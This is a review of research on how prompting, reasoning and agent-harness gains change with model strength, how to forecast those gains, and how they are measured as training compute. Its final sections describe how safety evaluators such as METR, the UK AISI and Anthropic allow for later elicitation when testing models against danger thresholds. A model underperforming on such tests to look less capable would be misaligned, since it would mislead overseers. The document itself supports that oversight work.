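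The reasoning models still failed almost 30% of the questions, so they had room to improve. If the step-by-step prompt had multiplied their odds of a correct answer by the same factor as in the other models, about 1.2, they would have gained 3.5 points. Size does not separate the two groups, since Qwen3 8B was one of the reasoning models that gained nothing and Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models without built-in reasoning.

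The groups consist of different models, so differences other than reasoning could matter. The researchers also compared the same model with reasoning on and off, but only with the direct prompt. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 68.1% to 70.2%. GPT-5.4's gain was nearly three times the largest average gain from any prompt among models without reasoning. Allowing eight times as many reasoning tokens added at most another 2.1 points, partly because the models used only 7% to 20% of the larger allowance.

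Such prompts can still affect reasoning models. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a planning task and found that two prompts to reason explicitly helped GPT-5 in its thinking mode but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often returned a refusal or a request for clarification instead of a solution. The stronger of the two GPT-5 models gained and the weaker one lost, so built-in reasoning does not guarantee that stronger models gain less.

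### Agent software and mid-level models

A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results. The software around it, often called a harness, supplies the prompts, tools and stored notes. A better harness can improve results much as a better prompt does.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested whether stronger models benefit more from improvements of this kind. An agent attempted a batch of tasks, then a second model read the records and rewrote the agent's instructions before the next batch. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks based on real GitHub issues, the second model could change only the agent's skills, written procedures that the agent can load when needed. Each task counted towards the score before the second model learned from it.

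The researchers tried three models in the rewriting role and reported only the best gain for each agent, which somewhat inflates all the gains. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified and on MCP-Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools. Starting scores are in percent and gains are in percentage points. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much the odds of success grew.

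| Agent model | SWE-bench, start | Gain | Odds multiplied by | MCP-Atlas, start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 3.6 | +4.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.7 | +19.3 | 2.6 | 25.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26.2 | +15.8 | 2.0 | 28.0 | +7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | +2.4 | 1.1 | 42.4 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | +2.8 | 1.2 | 54.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | +2.6 | 1.2 | 61.0 | +3.6 |

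Mid-strength models gained the most points on both benchmarks. Lin and colleagues say the strongest models gained little because they had little room to improve, and the weakest because they failed to use the new instructions.

The odds suggest almost the reverse for SWE-bench. Qwen3 32B improved its odds about as much as the mid-level models did, so its small gain in points could come mostly from its very low starting score. The Claude models still failed between a quarter and a third of the tasks, yet their odds barely improved. Unless most of those tasks were out of reach for some other reason, a lack of room to improve cannot fully explain the Claude models' small gains. They may already have known most of what was in the new skills.

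The weakest model did have trouble using instructions on a third benchmark, SkillsBench. Qwen3 32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When they loaded one, Qwen3 32B followed its advice 14% of the time and Opus 76%. Qwen3 235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time. Qwen3 32B's score for following the instructions also fell as it worked, from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end. Long tasks may therefore require a minimum level of ability that writing a single function does not.

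On SkillsBench, Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 15.1 points, but the weakest model gained 5.8 and Qwen3 235B only 1.1, so the gains did not rise and then fall smoothly with model strength.

Another study seems to contradict the peak. In *HarnessX* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B, the weakest model tested, gained most from improved agent software on each of three benchmarks, including 18.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. But it started at 23.6% there, close to the 20.7% at which Qwen3 235B started in the study by Lin and colleagues and gained 19.3 points. The two results agree if the starting score matters more than a model's rank within the study. (*HarnessX* allowed two attempts per task, so the scores are not strictly comparable.)

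Gains also shrink from one model generation to the next. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate agent software, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a minimal version on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands's advantage over the minimal version fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and SWE-agent's fell from 9.6 to 4.1. The decline was less regular among DeepSeek models, though the strongest one gained very little.

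### Information that the model cannot know

Training can teach a model to reason, but not what a particular customer wants or what a function in a private project returns. The benefit of supplying such facts in a prompt should therefore depend less on the model's capability than the benefit of recommending a way of thinking.

Khojah and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt. For each of 221 Python functions, they wrote 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional additions: input-output examples, a request to think step by step, the role of a careful software developer, the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs), and a list of available packages. They gave these prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a 22B Mistral model.

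Only signatures and examples significantly improved correctness, and both give the model information about the function it has to write. The step-by-step request and the developer role had no significant effect on correctness. The list of packages gave the model more information but did not help either, and combining techniques brought no significant further improvement. Khojah and colleagues describe the overall effects as modest.

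The replication by Rudyk and colleagues shows a similar division. In each of the four models with the highest direct scores, the two prompts that contained examples raised the number of solved tasks, while the two that only gave advice on reasoning lowered it, though most of these differences are small. GPT-4o also solved five more tasks with the contrastive prompt than with the examples alone, so facts about the function may not be the only useful part of that prompt.

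Every prompt left out much of the information these tasks require. Of the 221 functions, 144 use code from elsewhere in the same class, file or project. A model that cannot see that code has to guess what the code does. This may be why GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and why giving it three attempts instead of one raised its score by only 1.1 points.

The largest gain in the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues also came from a missing fact. When the models translated Python functions into Java, they often wrote a whole class, while the tests expected a single function. GPT-4o scored zero and o1-mini 8.5%. One example of the required format raised them to 77.6% and 80.3%. A reasoning model thus gained 72 points from a prompt that contained no advice on how to reason. (The gain says nothing about skill at translation, which both models evidently already had.)

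Information has to be correct to help. Another method in that study had the model invent tests for the translated program and use them as guidance. When the model could not run the program and correct mistakes, this method lowered o1-mini's score on Java-to-Python translation to 90.0%, from 95.4% with a single example. Some of the invented tests did not match the original program, yet they were presented to the model as facts.

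A weaker model can give a stronger one useful information if it has seen something the stronger one has not. In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 left out a step that filters certain events from the data and scored 0.67. With a skill that Qwen3.5 9B wrote from records of earlier attempts, Opus included the step and scored 1.0. A skill written by Opus described the same procedure and had the same effect. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst of the seven models in the rewriting role differed by at most 3.1 points. In the planning experiments, by contrast, plans from weak models often lowered a strong coder's score, because those plans contained only the weaker model's own reasoning.

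Clearer requirements seem to help outside programming too. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares raw requests with versions improved using a checklist, across four types of task and three AI systems. The checklist versions were rated highest and usually needed only one exchange. Having the model ask clarifying questions also helped, but less consistently.

Developers' advice has not always followed this distinction. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompting Science Report 4* that Google's guide for Vertex AI recommended assigning the model a role, and that Anthropic's documentation included templates such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst." They found that expert roles did not improve factual accuracy, and they recommend task-specific instructions instead. For reasoning models, developers were already advising simpler prompts. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI discouraged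 complex prompts for its o1 models in 2024. DeepSeek recommended using R1 without worked examples because they lowered its scores.

The benefit of adding information to a prompt can also shrink. A stronger model may infer a function's signature from its description, and an agent with access to the project can look it up. Neither can recover a requirement that nobody has written down. Rudyk and colleagues left signatures out of their replication, so it is unknown whether providing them, one of the two techniques that worked in the original experiment, helps newer models less.

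## Predicting a stronger model's gain from weaker models

Predicting how much a prompt will help next year's models requires extrapolating from today's. Extending the trend in gain against model strength can mislead, because a gain often rises and then falls as models get stronger. On the MultiArith problems, for example, PaLM gained more from chain-of-thought examples at 62B parameters than at 8B or 540B, so extrapolating from the two smaller models would have greatly overestimated the gain at 540B.

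It is safer to predict the stronger model's scores with and without the technique, then take the difference. Each score usually rises with a model's strength and levels off near the maximum, which makes it easier to extrapolate than the difference between them.

### Two curves instead of one

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) develops a method of this kind. It starts with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover subjects including knowledge, common sense, maths and programming.

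They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's eight scores to three weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. Three numbers can replace eight with little loss because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The first sum, roughly a model's overall ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together for about 97%. The second sum emphasised maths and programming, and the third mainly programming.

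Next, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the models' scores on the task they wanted to predict. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers, its predicted score is

h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where σ is the logistic function. The fit chooses the weights β, the offset α and the highest reachable score h, which the researchers kept between 80% and 100%. They fitted one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it. To forecast a stronger model's gain, they calculated its three numbers from its benchmark scores, read a predicted score off each curve and took the difference.

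Each curve has its own weights, so one can be steeper than the other and the two can cross. The crossing point is then a threshold in capability instead of parameter count. In an invented example, capability x is a single number, the direct score is σ(x − 3) and the score with the technique is σ(2x − 4).

| Capability x | Direct | With the technique | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 1.8% | −2.9 |
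| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 50.0% | +23.1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 88.1% | +38.1 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 98.2% | +25.1 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 99.8% | +11.7 |

The technique harms models below a capability of 1 and helps those above it. A straight line fitted to the first three gains would predict a gain of about 59 points at capability 5, but the direct score there is less than 12 points below the maximum. Two S-shaped curves fitted to the same three models would predict the correct gain if the scores had no noise.

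### What the held-out tests covered

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on the GSM8K maths problems with two techniques. For chain-of-thought prompting, they followed the 2022 study by Wei and colleagues and compared prompts containing eight worked examples with prompts whose examples gave only answers. For majority voting, they had a model write five chains of reasoning and took the most common final answer. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks that measured capability, because predicting GSM8K scores from themselves would have been trivial.

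They fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 models trained with more. The predictions were accurate both with and without the techniques, and more reliable than predictions from parameter counts or training computation. The gain from chain-of-thought grew much faster with capability than the gain from majority voting. A selection of 12 of the 47 models was enough to reproduce the main trends, so a developer would not need to test dozens.

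Accurate scores do not guarantee an accurate gain, however. The researchers measured the error of each curve separately. If two predicted scores are each typically off by four points, and the errors are independent, the predicted gain is typically off by about 5.7 points. Many gains reported for code are smaller than that. The errors may partly cancel because both predictions use the same capability numbers, but measuring the errors separately does not show how much they cancel.

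The 30 stronger models were already public when the researchers designed their method, so they could have accidentally tuned it to those models. To guard against this, they published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The main results of this check concern four BIG-Bench tasks, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent. The curves predicted the new models' scores on these tasks well, but those scores don't measure how much prompting improves performance. Neither does another experiment, in which curves fitted to weaker models predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

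The evidence on gains therefore comes from the held-out test on GSM8K and a similar test of chain-of-thought on BIG-Bench Hard. None of the experiments measured a prompting gain in code generation. They used HumanEval, a programming benchmark, only as one of the measures of capability. HumanEval and the MMLU exam had much more weight in the curve with chain-of-thought than in the one without. Models that were better at programming gained more from written reasoning in maths, but this does not show that they would gain more from it in programming.

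### Forecasts from models that still score near zero

Fitting an S-shaped curve requires some models whose scores have started to rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to forecast a stronger model's score when every available model still scores at about the level of guessing.

Researchers found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes scores start to rise in weaker models than few-shot prompting does. Fine-tuning on more examples makes the rise start in even weaker models. So they fine-tuned weak models on varying amounts of data, recorded where the rise began for each amount, and extrapolated to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

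They described each rise with a bent line,

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's training loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the steepness of the rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins. It depends on the number of training examples D according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C,

where the fit chooses k, a and C. Setting D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt gives the forecast.

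The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made the forecast from copies of the 3B model saved at different points in training and checked it against the 7B and 13B models. On all four tasks, none of which was programming, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which few-shot scores began to rise. They then left out the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU, the first model past the point where scores began to rise had used 4.3 times as much training computation as the models in the earliest successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a set of commonsense questions.

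Snell and colleagues contrast this short distance with the 1,000-fold range over which OpenAI had predicted scores that were already rising. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though another with less data succeeded.

Their code test used the APPS programming problems and the three open Llama 2 models. With a few-shot prompt, the 7B and 13B models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70B model solved 0.16%. The researchers fine-tuned all three and forecast that few-shot scores would begin to rise at a loss 0.15 below the 70B model's. A Llama 2 model would need about 325B parameters to reach that loss, with a 90% interval from 250B to 500B. No Llama 2 model that large exists, so nobody can check the forecast directly.

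The conversion also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 in loss can be generous, since a difference of 0.15 separates a 70B model from one more than four times as large. The forecast also applies only to Llama 2's training data, which Meta reportedly did not optimise for code. A model family trained on more code would probably start to improve at a smaller size.

Snell and colleagues forecast the point at which one kind of score starts to rise above its lowest level. They did not try to predict how high the score would go or compare two prompts. Forecasting a prompting gain would require predicting the whole score curve for each prompt.

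### Whether a fit holds for later models

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues extrapolated to stronger models from roughly the same period. But training methods change, so a curve fitted this year may not describe models released next year. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026.

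They estimated the score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, which is the computation spent on training the base model. They defined this upper limit as the score that 98% of models with that much computation fall below, counting only models that had further training afterwards. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the limit for one period of release dates, then checked how many models in the next period exceeded it. The four periods ran up to March 2025, and a separate check included later releases.

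If the old curve still holds, 2% of the newer models should exceed it. The actual share was within two percentage points of this on four of the six benchmarks. These four test scientific knowledge, broad professional knowledge, multi-step reasoning over stories, and the mixed tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Two points is a loose standard, because it allows twice as many models above the curve as intended. On competition maths and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions, newer models kept exceeding the old curve with the same pretraining computation.

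Forecasts went out of date fastest in maths, which is also where chain-of-thought prompts have helped most and where researchers have most often wanted to predict a prompting gain. Zhang and colleagues found that base models scored far below the upper limit on competition maths but close to it on professional knowledge. Post-training therefore seems to contribute much more in maths, and it has been changing quickly.

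Their benchmarks did not include code generation, and they measured scores, not gains. They also compared periods only at amounts of computation that occurred in both, which tests whether a curve holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models. A forecast for a future model usually depends on both.

### How a projection fails, and in which direction

A forecast fitted only to models below the rise will usually be too low. In the invented example, a developer who tested only models at capabilities 0 and 1 would conclude that the technique is harmful or useless, although it adds 38 points at capability 3. PaLM 8B's small loss on GSM8K in 2022 would have misled a forecaster in the same way.

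Fitting curves to such weak models can overestimate or underestimate the gain. Suppose a model solves one task in 1,000 with a direct prompt and two with the technique. The technique seems to double the odds of success, and the same doubling would give a gain of 17 percentage points to a stronger model that solves half the tasks directly. If the weak model had by chance solved only one task with the technique, the forecast would be no gain, and if it had solved four, the forecast would be 30 points.

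A changed baseline usually makes the forecast gain too high. Suppose the curves, fitted to models that reason only when asked, predict that a new model will score 40% directly and 70% with a chain-of-thought prompt. If the new model reasons unprompted on 80% of the problems, as accurately as when prompted, it scores 64% directly, and the gain is six points instead of 30. The prediction for the prompted score was right, so comparing both scores with their forecasts would reveal the cause. From the gain alone, the technique would seem to have stopped working. The forecast gain is too low if the fitted models reason unprompted and the new model does not, for example because its user has forbidden comments in code.

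Such a change can be abrupt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, starting around when models began producing reasoning tokens. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and letting models compute for longer, so the effects are hard to distinguish. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed a single straight-line trend. Faster progress in maths therefore need not mean an equally large speed-up on every kind of programming test.

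Training can also teach a model what the prompt used to supply. A gain forecast from weaker models will then be too high, even if the evaluator controls for unprompted reasoning. This may be why the Claude agents gained so little from written procedures on SWE-bench.

But training sometimes makes a technique useful to a model that could not use it before. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B further and enabled it to benefit from test feedback, so a forecast based on the original model would have been too low. Similarly, a forecast based on the small models of 2022 would have missed the large gains that models below 35B now get from chain-of-thought on GSM8K.

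Forecasts that assume a constant gain in points or extend a straight line are too high when the stronger model is near the benchmark's ceiling. S-shaped curves avoid most of this error, but only if they level off at the right height. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests that no correct program can pass, and a technique triples the odds of success on the rest. A model with a direct score of 85% would gain 3.3 points, but a forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would predict a gain of 9.4. Weak models reveal little about the ceiling because their scores are far below it.

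The ceiling causes the opposite error when someone measures strong models on an easy benchmark and applies the result to harder work. For instance, GPT-4o's tiny gain from a chain-of-thought prompt on HumanEval is weak evidence of how much it would gain on problems it usually fails.

### Choosing an axis for the forecast

Parameter count is an unreliable axis for predicting gains, though it is convenient because developers of open models publish it. Models of similar size can differ greatly in ability, as Qwen3.5 27B and the older Qwen3 32B did in the planning tests. Suppose two 7B models have capabilities of 1 and 3 in the invented example, so the technique gains them 0 and 38 points. Any curve against parameter count must give both models the same forecast, and even the best compromise, 19 points, is wrong by 19 points for each.

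Training computation is a somewhat better measure than model size because it also reflects the amount of data, but it does not capture the quality of the data or the purpose of the training. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family, overall ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The lines differed between families, as did the growth of prompting gains. Microsoft's Phi models, trained on synthetic text, and the DeepSeek-Coder models began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting with less training computation than other families, but their gains then grew more slowly.

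Snell and colleagues saw a similar effect in two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. MMLU scores began to rise earlier in the second version, and the fine-tuning method correctly predicted this from the 3B models alone. Models of the same size were therefore at different distances from the point where scores begin to rise.

A capability axis avoids these problems by placing each model according to what it can already do. It also works for commercial models whose size and training computation are secret, which rules out the other two axes for most of the strongest models. Ruan and colleagues convert capability into the training computation a Llama 2 model would need to match it, but only to make their charts easier to read. (Researchers can also express a prompting gain itself as an amount of training computation.)

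This axis overstates the capability of a model whose training data included the benchmark problems, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct for this. Some of their eight benchmarks, such as GSM8K, can no longer separate the best models. If newer models reason unprompted on the benchmarks, the axis also includes part of the gain that the forecaster is trying to predict.

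A forecast along a capability axis estimates how much a model at a given level will gain from prompting. It doesn't give a date, because when such a model will arrive has to be predicted separately.

### How quickly training loss has been falling

Loss is another possible axis, and recent figures from OpenAI show that it can change unevenly. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The logarithm of perplexity is the same quantity as the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

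OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year until February 2026 and has grown at a rate of about 17% a year since.

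A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected the next 0.1 drop in loss to take four and a half years. At the new rate, it takes less than eight months. If a prompting gain depends on loss, a projection made at the start of 2026 could therefore have been right about how the gain changes with loss but wrong by years about when the gain would appear.

The size of the break is uncertain. METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions two possible problems with the data, a small test sample and a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The cause is also disputed. In a LessWrong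 comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied all the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the new rate may not last.

A correct forecast of loss would still leave out much of what determines prompting gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can help predict a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company introduced its reasoning models in that period. A forecast based only on loss would have predicted almost no change in the gain from a step-by-step prompt over those years, even though models were learning to reason without one.

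Loss has fallen faster since February, but Techkoll reports no matching break in two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use a long answer, which affect benchmark scores but not the base model's loss. Chain-of-thought prompts rely on a similar skill, so two models with the same loss could gain very different amounts from the same prompt.

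## Prompting gains measured as training compute, and the allowance evaluators make

Before releasing a model, a developer may need to judge how much its abilities could later improve through better prompts. Percentage points are a poor unit for this, because ten points on one benchmark may reflect a larger improvement than ten on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, for prompts, tools and other improvements that developers add after a model's initial training. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score as much as the technique did.

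### Reading the gain from a curve

An evaluator plots the direct scores of several models against their training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% directly and 55% with a prompting technique. If the curve of direct scores reaches 55% at compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. Ideally, the models come from one family, and each scores as high as its training compute allows.

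Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores rather than running experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on a gain. In 2022 tests on GSM8K maths problems, PaLM 62B solved 29.9% with chain-of-thought examples, while PaLM 540B solved 17.9% when answering without written reasoning. Both models had trained on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one had used about nine times as much training compute (540 / 62). Chain-of-thought prompting was therefore worth more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

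The scores are not enough to determine how much more computation the gain is worth. A straight line through the direct scores at 62B and 540B, plotted against the logarithm of computation, gives an estimate of about 200 times the computation, while a line through the scores at 8B and 62B gives about 7,000 times. Both lines extend far beyond the data. Davidson and colleagues also used a straight-line fit for a maths model that combined fine-tuning with majority voting. They estimated that the combination was worth 1.2 million times the computation on one benchmark, and called some of these estimates implausibly high.

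### Estimates for different tasks and models

The table shows their estimates for chain-of-thought prompting. The last two rows use scores that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for a different family of models.

| Model | Task | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | GSM8K maths problems | more than 9 |
| PaLM 8B and 62B | Commonsense questions about sport | about 9 |
| PaLM 8B | Joining letters taken from several words | more than 67 |
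| 52B model | Seven sets of mostly knowledge and commonsense questions | 1.2 to 2 |
| 52B model | AQuA maths questions | 0.05 |

The AQuA figure is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because the family's 175B model did worse than the 52B one without reasoning. Yet chain-of-thought raised the 175B model's score on that benchmark by more than ten points. They attribute the low figures in the fourth row partly to the tasks, which involve less mathematics. PaLM 540B had also trained on too little text for its size, which lowered the score that smaller models had to beat. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest estimate when several pairs of models gave different ones for a benchmark. For most tasks outside mathematics and symbol puzzles, a gain below two is probably the better guide.

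None of their figures for code measures the effect of a prompt alone. The closest is for LATS, an agent that writes, tests and revises many programs. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic few-shot prompt on HumanEval. If GPT-4 used ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5, as outside estimates suggest, the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than ten times the training computation. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem. AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, gained the equivalent of about six times the training computation from a set of training and selection techniques, and more than 100 times from writing a million programs per problem instead of 1,000. Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that a model had written and checked itself was equivalent to more than 22 times the training computation.

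The lower-bound rule can be fragile for code, as the planning experiments of Wang and colleagues show. Qwen3 4B and 8B both solved 24.6% of the contest problems directly, and the 4B model solved 25.0% with its own plans. If the two models were trained on equal amounts of text, this gain of less than one problem counts under the rule as worth more than twice the training compute.

### Where the unit becomes unstable

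In the earlier example with two S-shaped curves, the technique always added exactly one unit of capability. If each additional unit takes ten times as much training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is ten for every model, although the gain in points ranges from 2 to 46. This consistency across models is the main advantage of measuring gains in compute.

A prompting gain is hard to measure as training compute where the curve is nearly flat. The next table shows how much the estimate changes when the model solves one more task with the technique. It uses the same example with a benchmark of 164 tasks, and assumes that the evaluator knows the direct curve exactly.

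| Direct score | Solved with technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Solved, one more task | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 6.3 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 50.0% | 144 | 9.7 | 145 | 10.4 |
| 98.2% | 163 | 3.5 | 164 | no finite value |

When scores are near the maximum, a difference of one task is enough to turn a modest gain into one that no amount of training could match. The compute ratio has no definite value when a whole range of small models scores zero with and without a technique, because any amount of training compute in that range gives the same score.

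No single compute-equivalent gain describes a technique with a true size threshold, because the gain varies with the model's capability. A gain of 1 means the technique changes nothing, and a gain below 1 means it does harm. In the example of crossing curves used for forecasting, where the technique harms weak models and helps strong ones, the gain is 0.1 at capability 0, 1 at the crossing point, 100 at capability 3 and 10,000 at capability 5.

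The size of the gain also depends on how it is defined. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could instead measure how much computation the technique saves at a fixed score. For a direct score at capability 3, that gives a factor of 10 instead of 100. They report each gain only at the scale of the original experiment and do not extrapolate it to larger models.

### The problem for someone testing a model

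A developer or outside tester measures a model with the prompts available today, but people may use it for years and find better prompts. If the test is meant to show that the model cannot, for example, carry out a cyberattack, the score has to be far enough below the danger level to allow for the improvement from better prompts.

Past gains are an uncertain basis for that allowance. The tester cannot leave out a technique that failed on a small model, because it may work on a larger one. Carrying over the gain from a technique that helps now would make the allowance too large if the technique adds nothing to the next model.

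METR (2024) tried to measure how much further effort could improve a model's performance. It ran GPT-4 as an agent on 195 tasks, with a little over a third of the weight on coding and computer systems. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's further training raised this to about 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, multiplying the odds of success by only about 1.4, and the gain was not statistically significant.

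METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. But its researchers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and they did not try many obvious techniques. They also chose tasks on which agents of this strength were likely to differ, which could have inflated the gains. A poor set-up can also make a model look less capable than it is. Two ready-made agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

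### What the guidance asks testers to do

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024) have the tester examine each failure and decide whether better prompting or training could easily fix it. If the model refused, broke a simple format or hit a wrongly set token limit, the tester corrects the problem and reruns the task, or counts the task as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical idea, the tester tries to improve its performance on separate practice tasks but still counts the failure on the real test. Some fixes would cause other problems, such as making an agent check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. In those cases, the tester may correct the failure or, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks, count it as a failure.

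Under these rules, small code models' losses from cut-off programs and unreadable formats would mostly not count against them. The guidelines also call for trying several versions of the prompts and tools and using the best. Doing this for every new model takes little effort and retests techniques that failed on its predecessors, in case they work only above a certain model size.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not tested whether the types of failure behave as expected.

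METR's example protocol (2024) has developers adjust a model's measured score for later elicitation and larger training runs before comparing it with a danger threshold. METR offered no general formula for the size of this adjustment, but the protocol points to METR's rough estimates of what elicitation adds. METR also did not yet have a rule it felt it could defend for deciding which scores call for which precautions, and gave only a very conservative bound. If a model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, METR thought a substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely, even after a further fourfold increase in scale.

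The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarized its own practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). In its checklist, AISI tells researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, including chain-of-thought, and to report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI gives no numerical margin, but it states that elicitation can help as much as five to twenty times more training compute. This range probably comes from Davidson and colleagues, who found that most techniques exceeded five. Their estimates extend beyond the range in both directions, since some techniques exceeded 20 and most of their second set of chain-of-thought estimates were below two.

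### Margins in the laboratories' policies

Anthropic has published the most specific numbers. According to Davidson and colleagues, its 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Anthropic presented these low bars as a safety buffer. If passing would otherwise mean succeeding in half of the attempts, the 10% rule allows for later techniques that multiply the odds of success by up to nine. That is well above METR's 1.4, but chain-of-thought examples had multiplied PaLM 62B's odds on MultiArith by about 36.

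The same policy included a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low.

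Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed full testing once its results in risk-relevant areas had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute includes better algorithms, so three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. Anthropic measured progress in fine-tuning and elicitation by calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of the improvements. In the full test, Anthropic assessed whether the model was likely to reach a danger threshold without "surprising advances" in widely available techniques. A prompt that starts to work only above some model size could be such an advance.

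It is hard to judge whether factors of four and six are large enough, because compute-equivalent gains vary widely. A chain-of-thought gain of 1.2 to 2 is within both factors, but the gain of more than nine on GSM8K exceeds them. A margin that is more than enough for knowledge questions could therefore be too small for mathematics, and nobody has comparable figures for prompts in code generation.

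The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contain no numerical margin for elicitation. Instead, the company publishes a risk report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months, and an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Frequent reports can account for new prompting techniques, but only after people have found them.

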